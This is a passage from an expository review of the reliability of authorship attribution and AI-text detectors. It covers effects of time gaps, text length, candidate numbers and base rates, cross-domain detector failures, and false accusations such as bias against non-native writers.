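For the time test, Kiefer and colleagues grouped pairs of texts by the time between them, from under one year to between nine and ten years. The F1 of the best review verifier fell from 0.90 at the shortest gap to 0.69 at the longest. On stories and forum posts it fell by about 0.08. A large part of the decline came after the first year.

Each gap had only 446 pairs of reviews, but a fall of 0.21 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less certain, because only people who used the site for at least nine years could supply same-author pairs for the longest gap, and their favourite series may have changed as well as their style. Kiefer and colleagues also ignored the earlier split when they drew these pairs, so some authors may have been in the training set, which could make all the scores too high.

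An F1 of 0.69 is close to the score for always answering "same author", but it could also come from a verifier that rejects too many same-author pairs. One that recognises 60% of same-author pairs and wrongly accepts 14% of the others has the same F1, with an accuracy of 73%. In that case, a lower threshold for old texts might help. Anyone comparing a new anonymous letter with letters from ten years ago should therefore validate the verifier on pairs with a similar time gap.

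Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in verification performance on texts written after the release of ChatGPT. AI assistance may still affect verification, because they had no record of which texts involved AI, and fan-fiction writers may use it less than other people.

### How much text is enough

Longer texts give a classifier more evidence, but there is no single minimum length. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (Eder, 2017) revised an earlier estimate of a 5,000-word minimum after testing 100 English novels by 33 authors. For each novel, Eder drew 100 random samples of words at each of many lengths and compared them with the other 99 novels. Many novels, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, needed fewer than 2,000 words for reliable attribution. Others never reached stable accuracy, even with very long samples.

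The figure of 2,000 words is probably too low for ordinary passages. Eder picked words at random from the whole novel, which averages out differences between scenes, whereas 2,000 consecutive words might all come from one conversation.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods on much shorter texts in ten languages, without training them on the benchmark. In one task, the methods searched 21,808 texts for any by the same author as a given text. The table shows how often the best method had one in its top five results. It also shows the lowest equal error rate in verification, the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections occur at the same rate.

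| Length in tokens | Same author in top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11 to 100 | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101 to 500 | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 | 54.3% | 4.8% |

The rows also differ in genre and language, and Huang and colleagues could not fully separate these from length. Genre alone had a large effect, with the best method succeeding on 84% of research papers but only 12% of shopping reviews. Ten tokens show little of a writer's style, so some successes on the shortest texts may come from repeated phrases or subjects.

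Text length matters even for models that recognise authors without a labelled sample. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

### A novel that the classifier gave to the wrong authors

In Eder's experiment, the classifier never attributed *Catriona* to its author, Robert Louis Stevenson, however long the samples were. Eder left the explanation for a later study.

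The test validated the method on most of the other novels, and it exposed the mistake on *Catriona* because its author is known. It could not establish whether the method would work on a particular anonymous novel, because the overall accuracy does not show whether that novel behaves like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Longer samples would reduce the random variation in the answers without correcting the wrong ones.

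Eder suggests checking whether the samples from a disputed text agree, using the Simpson index:

index = p₁² + p₂² + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples that the classifier assigns to each candidate. The index is 1 if all 100 samples go to one author and 0.25 if they are evenly divided among four. For *Catriona*, the answers were inconsistent, which would have warned a researcher not to conclude that Stevenson did not write it. The index cannot detect a classifier that is consistently wrong, however. If every sample pointed to the same wrong author, it would be 1.

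### The number of candidates

Each additional candidate is another person whose writing might happen to resemble the disputed text. Luyckx and Daelemans (2011), in *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, showed how quickly accuracy can fall as candidates are added. Their largest test used essays of about 1,400 words by 145 students, all on the same documentary. They cut each essay into ten fragments, trained on nine and tested on the tenth.

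In *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis*, Matsubara, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 186 shopping reviews per author. They compared a fine-tuned BERT with logistic regression on TF-IDF weights for character n-grams.

| Candidates | Student essays, character trigrams | Shopping reviews, TF-IDF | Shopping reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
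| 2 | 77.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| 145 | 10.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | 51.0% | 50.1% |

An accuracy of 10.6% among 145 students is still about 15 times better than guessing. But accuracy in both studies would probably be lower on new texts. In the first, the training and test fragments came from the same essay. In the second, random folds could put one person's reviews of similar products in both the training and test sets.

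BERT's small lead disappeared as the number of candidates grew. With 600 and 800 candidates, BERT's accuracy averaged 47% and 44% and varied widely between folds, while TF-IDF scored 59% and 55%. With 1,000 candidates, TF-IDF placed the true author among its top ten for 74.5% of reviews. Such a shortlist can help an investigator even when the first name on it is often wrong.

Validating features on one pair of authors also gives little reason to trust them on another pair. When Luyckx and Daelemans chose the 100 best character trigrams for each of two pairs of students, the two lists had only about 5% in common.

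### When the author may not be a candidate

An attribution system normally has to choose one of its candidates, even if someone else wrote the text. In the sailing-and-chess example, suppose a third person, C, writes about sailing and shares A's style cue. The logistic regression that uses both cues gives A a probability of 98.7%. It was trained only to tell A from B, so this high probability is not evidence against C.

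The 2019 PAN competition tested this situation on small samples of fan fiction. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution Task at PAN 2019* (Kestemont, Stamatatos and colleagues, 2019) describes 20 test problems in four languages. Each problem had 63 training texts, seven by each of nine candidate authors. The test texts came from a fandom absent from the training texts, and people outside the candidate list wrote half of them. A system could leave a text unattributed.

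Nearly all the entries used an ordinary classifier and left a text unattributed when the classifier's confidence was low. One of the organisers' baselines, for example, did this if the probabilities of the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1. This rule rejects texts that resemble two candidates about equally, but it would attribute C's sailing text to A. The best entry had a macroaveraged F1 of 0.690 over the nine candidates.

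Kestemont and colleagues then recalculated the scores with fewer texts by outsiders. With one outsider's text for every five by candidates, the winner's F1 rose to 0.773, although its answers had not changed. Recall depends only on texts by the candidates and stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from higher precision. A score from a test with few outsiders will therefore be too high for a case with many.

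A method designed for unknown authors can still do worse than others. Another baseline accepted a candidate only if the disputed text repeatedly resembled that person's writing more than it resembled texts by unrelated people. It scored 0.395, the lowest of the three baselines.

Any rejection threshold also has to work on texts the developer has not seen. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which language model wrote a book, tests this by setting the threshold on development data and keeping it unchanged for new domains and unknown models.

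A list of candidate authors can raise a model's accuracy, but it can also cause errors when the true author is missing from it. Desai and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote 2,000 anonymous reviews of research papers. Its accuracy was 55.4% without a list and 76.1% with a public list of 3,672 reviewers. The true reviewer was missing from the list for 15.9% of the reviews, although the prompt stated that the author had to be on it. These reviews account for about two thirds of the model's errors with the list.

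### One true match in a hundred

Verification allows for unknown authors, because the system can reject every candidate, but its positive answers become unreliable when true matches are rare. Suppose a verifier recognises 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 5% of other pairs. In 10,000 comparisons that include 100 true matches, it accepts 90 of the true matches and 495 of the other 9,900 pairs. Only 90 of its 585 positive answers, or about 15%, are right.

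In general, if π is the share of comparisons that are true matches, h is the share of true matches that the verifier accepts and f is the share of other pairs that it accepts,

precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

| True matches among all comparisons | Share of positive answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

AVShift and CrossNews both use balanced pairs, as in the first row. Searching a forum for the author of one post is much closer to the last two rows. A shift in genre can lower precision further. If the rate of wrong acceptances doubles to 10% on the new texts, precision in the 1-in-100 case falls to about 8%.

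In that case, nine out of ten positive answers would be right only if the verifier wrongly accepted no more than about 0.1% of pairs by different authors. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 independent pairs by different authors with no wrong acceptances. Ten authors form only 45 pairs of authors, so a corpus of their texts cannot show this.

The best verifier overall in AuthBench had an equal error rate of 7.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 1,650 of the 21,808 texts in each search. Many of the texts by other authors in this test were probably easy to reject because they were in another language. When Huang and colleagues used the same model to rank the texts, a text by the right author appeared in the top five only 24.7% of the time.

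## Detectors of machine-written text: many examples from few sources

A detector of machine-written text is an authorship classifier with two "authors", human and machine. Language models can easily generate training texts, so developers of detectors often have tens of thousands of examples, but most come from a few models and a few kinds of writing. Detectors are therefore a good test of whether more data from the same sources helps a classifier with texts from other sources. Their most harmful error is usually the false positive, a human text labelled as machine-written, because it can lead to an accusation of cheating.

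### A detector trained on 35,000 texts

Rehman and Islam (2026), in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, followed ordinary good practice. Their human texts are web pages that Reddit users had linked to by 2019, and their machine texts are paraphrases of such pages by GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Claude. They split about 58,500 texts at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, for five epochs. Validation accuracy peaked at 98.21% in the second epoch, while training accuracy kept rising to 99.58%, so they used the model saved after the second epoch. It classified 97.53% of the test texts correctly, missing 0.67% of the machine texts and flagging 4.28% of the human texts as machine-written.

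These figures are reliable for new texts from the same source. With nearly 6,000 human test texts, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 3.8% to 4.8%, and choosing the best of five checkpoints on 11,708 validation texts adds little winner's bias. The machine texts paraphrase the human ones, so the detector can't easily use topic to tell them apart. The results are evidence that the detector can distinguish this kind of web page from paraphrases by these three models, but not that it would work on student essays, texts that a model writes from scratch, or the output of newer models.

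Rehman and Islam also trained a version without any Claude texts and tested it on Claude's paraphrases. It caught all of them and flagged 3.07% of the human texts. This is better evidence than a random split, but only the generator was new. The human texts came from the same collection, and Claude had received the same instruction to rephrase each paragraph. Formatting may also have helped. The human texts had standardised quotation marks and line breaks, while the LLaMA and Claude outputs were left almost raw, so a detector that had learned to recognise LLaMA's curly quotation marks might have caught Claude's too.

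### Scores on new sources

*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose 23,707 training texts were essays, news and 19th-century fiction. The test set added texts from models absent from training and texts written to escape detection. One baseline was a linear support vector machine with TF-IDF features. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) gives its mean score over five measures, where 1 is perfect, as 0.978 on the validation set. Its mean score on the test set was 0.922. The validation score may be slightly too high because the organisers took the baseline's features from the validation set.

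*mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025), by the winner of that competition, also tested detectors on MIX2k, a set of 2,000 texts from 18 datasets, 75 generators and seven languages. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, made only two mistakes on PAN's 3,589 validation texts, but its accuracy on MIX2k was 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The larger Qwen3-14B did better on MIX2k, with 65% accuracy, even though it made one more mistake on the validation texts.

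Other teams saw similar drops. Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (*Unibuc*, 2025) reported an F1 of about 0.994 in their own experiments, but their official F1 was 0.905. Condrey (*Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, 2026) trained a detector on solutions to mathematics problems, but 84% of the test set came from other fields, mainly business. One shortcut was a "Final Answer" heading, typical of the model DeepSeek-R1, that appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and none of the test examples.

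*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts covering 27 generators and ten domains, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on nine domains at a time and tested it on the tenth.

The table compares each detector's scores on texts from its training source and on new texts. The measures differ between rows. The MIX2k false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and F1.

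| Detector | New texts | Score, training source | Score, new texts | False positives, training source | False positives, new texts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-Sentinel | Claude paraphrases | 97.5% accuracy | 98.5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | Rehman and Islam |
| TF-IDF baseline | PAN 2025 test | 0.978 mean score | 0.922 | 5.2% | 10.6% | PAN, Bevendorff and colleagues |
| TF-IDF baseline | MIX2k | 0.978 mean score | 0.582 | 5.2% | 53.1% | PAN, Macko |
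| Qwen3-8B | MIX2k | 0.9996 mean score | 0.497 | at most 0.2% | 3.1% | Macko |
| Qwen3-14B | MIX2k | 0.9994 mean score | 0.632 | at most 0.2% | 14.1% | Macko |
| Unibuc | PAN 2025 test | 0.994 F1 | 0.905 | – | 1.1% | Marchitan and colleagues, Bevendorff and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | Held-out MAGE domains | 0.982 AUC | 0.934 | – | at least 60.4% | Shen and colleagues |
| Features from mathematics solutions | Mostly business | 0.97 F1 | 0.69 | – | – | Condrey |

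Detectors can miss machine-written texts or flag human ones. On MIX2k, Qwen3-8B flagged few human texts but detected only 17.5% of the machine texts. RoBERTa assigned a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written to 60.4% of the human texts from unseen domains. Its AUC fell just from 0.982 to 0.934, because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts.

F1 can also be high when a detector produces many false positives. One entry in the 2025 competition labelled every human text as machine-written and still had an F1 of 0.906, because most of the test texts were machine-written.

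### New genres and new generators

Detectors often lose more accuracy on new genres than on new generators. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify text as human, machine or mixed, using student theses and paper abstracts from a dataset called FAID. Accuracy was 93.7% on new texts of the same kind, 92.7% with unseen generators and 72.7% on essays for IELTS, an English test. It was 67.7% when both the genre and the generators were new.

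*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Russian detector. The detector had an AUC of 0.997 on texts from OpenAI's models when those texts were held out of training. It flagged 31% of the human texts in the test when texts written for search engines were held out, compared with 9% when literary prose was held out and 4% when news or science was held out.

Part of the reason is that a new generator changes only the machine texts, while a new genre changes the human texts too. With a new generator, the detector's false-positive rate stays about the same if the human texts still come from the same source.

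However, detectors do not always do well on text from new generators. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa detector had an average AUC of 0.60 across 11 generators in RAID, a large public benchmark, and 0.44 on one of them. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports that another model, with just 4 million parameters, reached 0.967 on RAID's test set. Thorat suspects that such datasets contain superficial cues that even a tiny model can learn.

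Results for a single generator can also vary between tests. In earlier experiments, Bevendorff and colleagues found OpenAI's o1 much harder to detect than other models. In the 2025 competition it was not particularly hard to detect, even with the same kind of TF-IDF detector. They suggest that the training texts from GPT-4.5 may have helped, or that 300 test texts were too few.

### More texts or more varied texts

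Thorat trained the same tiny version of BERT on five datasets and tested each detector on all five. The table gives the number of texts used for training and the number of domains and generators in each full dataset. The last column shows each detector's average AUC on the other four datasets.

| Training dataset | Training texts | Domains | Generators | AUC, same dataset | Average AUC, other datasets |
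|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTrace | 173,511 | 9 | 19 | 0.963 | 0.905 |
| DACTYL | 167,099 | 12 | 25 | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| MAGA-Bench | 71,903 | 10 | 12 | 0.991 | 0.871 |
| Personagen and Stack Exchange | 25,565 | 4 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.790 |
| DetectRL | 205,914 | 4 | 4 | 0.984 | 0.762 |

The detector with the most training texts did worst on other datasets, and the three trained on the most varied datasets did best. A detector's AUC on its training dataset was a poor guide to its performance on the others, since the detector with the lowest AUC there had the second-best average elsewhere. Five datasets are too few to separate the effects of domains, generators and prompts, and Thorat adjusted some settings by hand for each dataset. Still, the results suggest that a larger sample alone is not enough to make a detector work well on new datasets.

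Varied training data does not guarantee success either. Shen and colleagues compared detectors by the share of machine texts they caught when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the human test texts. On peer reviews, the detector trained on MAGE, which covers ten domains and 27 generators, caught 52.9%. A detector trained on just 1,000 texts from another benchmark, MIRAGE, caught 89.1%. Half of those texts were human, and the other half were versions of the same texts polished by GPT-3.5. The pairing may have helped, because it prevents a detector from using topic to distinguish human from machine text. On FAID, though, both detectors caught only about 4% of the machine texts. Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on several benchmarks together, but these still performed far worse on the benchmark left out than a detector trained on it could.

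Performance fell despite an even larger sample in PAN's second task of 2025, in which systems sorted texts into six kinds of human and machine collaboration. The organisers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 288,918 texts. Its recall, averaged over the six categories, fell from 68.7% on the development set to 48.3% on a test set with new domains and generators. Overall accuracy stayed at about 57%, but the categories had very different proportions in the two sets, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model transferred well.

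### Detectors that held up

Macko's detector, trained on PAN's texts, won the 2025 competition with a mean score of 0.989, against 0.929 for the runner-up, and flagged only 0.6% of the human texts. When the organisers ran it again as a baseline in 2026, it scored 0.968, and only two teams scored higher. Its success was partly due to familiar genres, since PAN had promised that the 2026 test would have new models but texts from the same domain. On MIX2k, the detector had an accuracy of 70% and flagged 21% of the human texts, even though Macko had used MIX2k to choose the checkpoint.

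Thorat built a broader training set by combining three datasets and discarding texts that small classifiers confidently got wrong, which left about 1.17 million texts. A ModernBERT detector trained on them had an AUC of at least 0.856 on each of nine test sets from other datasets. Its mean score on PAN's 2026 test was 0.960. Adjusting its probabilities raised this to 0.974, just below the winner's 0.975, but the texts used for the adjustment included some from PAN's 2025 training set.

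DeBERTa, trained on the same texts, ranked the 2026 test texts almost as well as ModernBERT (AUC 0.989 against 0.994). But its classification threshold did not transfer well to those texts, and its accuracy was about 80%, against 94% for ModernBERT.

A detector can also transfer well to a new dataset without any special method. Shen and colleagues tested their MAGE detector on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 89.6% of the machine texts, compared with 80.1% on MAGE itself.

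Prompting a language model avoids training on a narrow sample. Condrey prompted two Claude models to classify each solution as human or machine-written and used the trained detector only when their answers differed. This raised the test F1 from 0.69 to 0.85, and Condrey won that task. The two models still made some of the same mistakes, especially on short texts.

### False accusations

OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's own tests, it flagged 26% of machine-written texts and 9% of human-written ones.

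The same year, Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Liang and colleagues argued that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary. However, the two groups of essays also differed in source, task and the writers' age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language background.

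In a later study, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors, by contrast, were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The two findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues tested existing detectors on essays from a new source, while the ETS detectors had been trained on essays from the same exam. Similarly, in the FAID experiment, further training on a small set of IELTS essays raised accuracy on new IELTS essays from 72.7% to 91.5%.

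Detectors may also flag formal human writing as machine-written. Without training on texts written for search engines, the Russian detector flagged 52% of the formal human texts in the test. Rehman and Islam warn that their detector may also give formal human prose high scores. In the 2025 competition, systems flagged an average of 15% of 22 human texts on unfamiliar topics. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts out of 22 could account for only about 9 percentage points, so the systems must have flagged others too.

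*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) calls false positives the most critical failure in education. If one student essay in ten were machine-written, about 28% of the essays DeBERTa-Sentinel flagged would be by humans, even if its error rates held for student essays. Rehman and Islam advise against using a detector's output as the only basis for a finding of misconduct.

A school or publisher can fairly easily check a detector's false-positive rate on the kind of text it receives, because texts written before capable chatbots existed are almost certainly human. If the detector flags none of 300 such texts by different writers, its false-positive rate on similar texts is below 1% with 95% confidence. The check is less informative if current students write about different subjects or come from different backgrounds, and it does not measure how many machine texts the detector misses.
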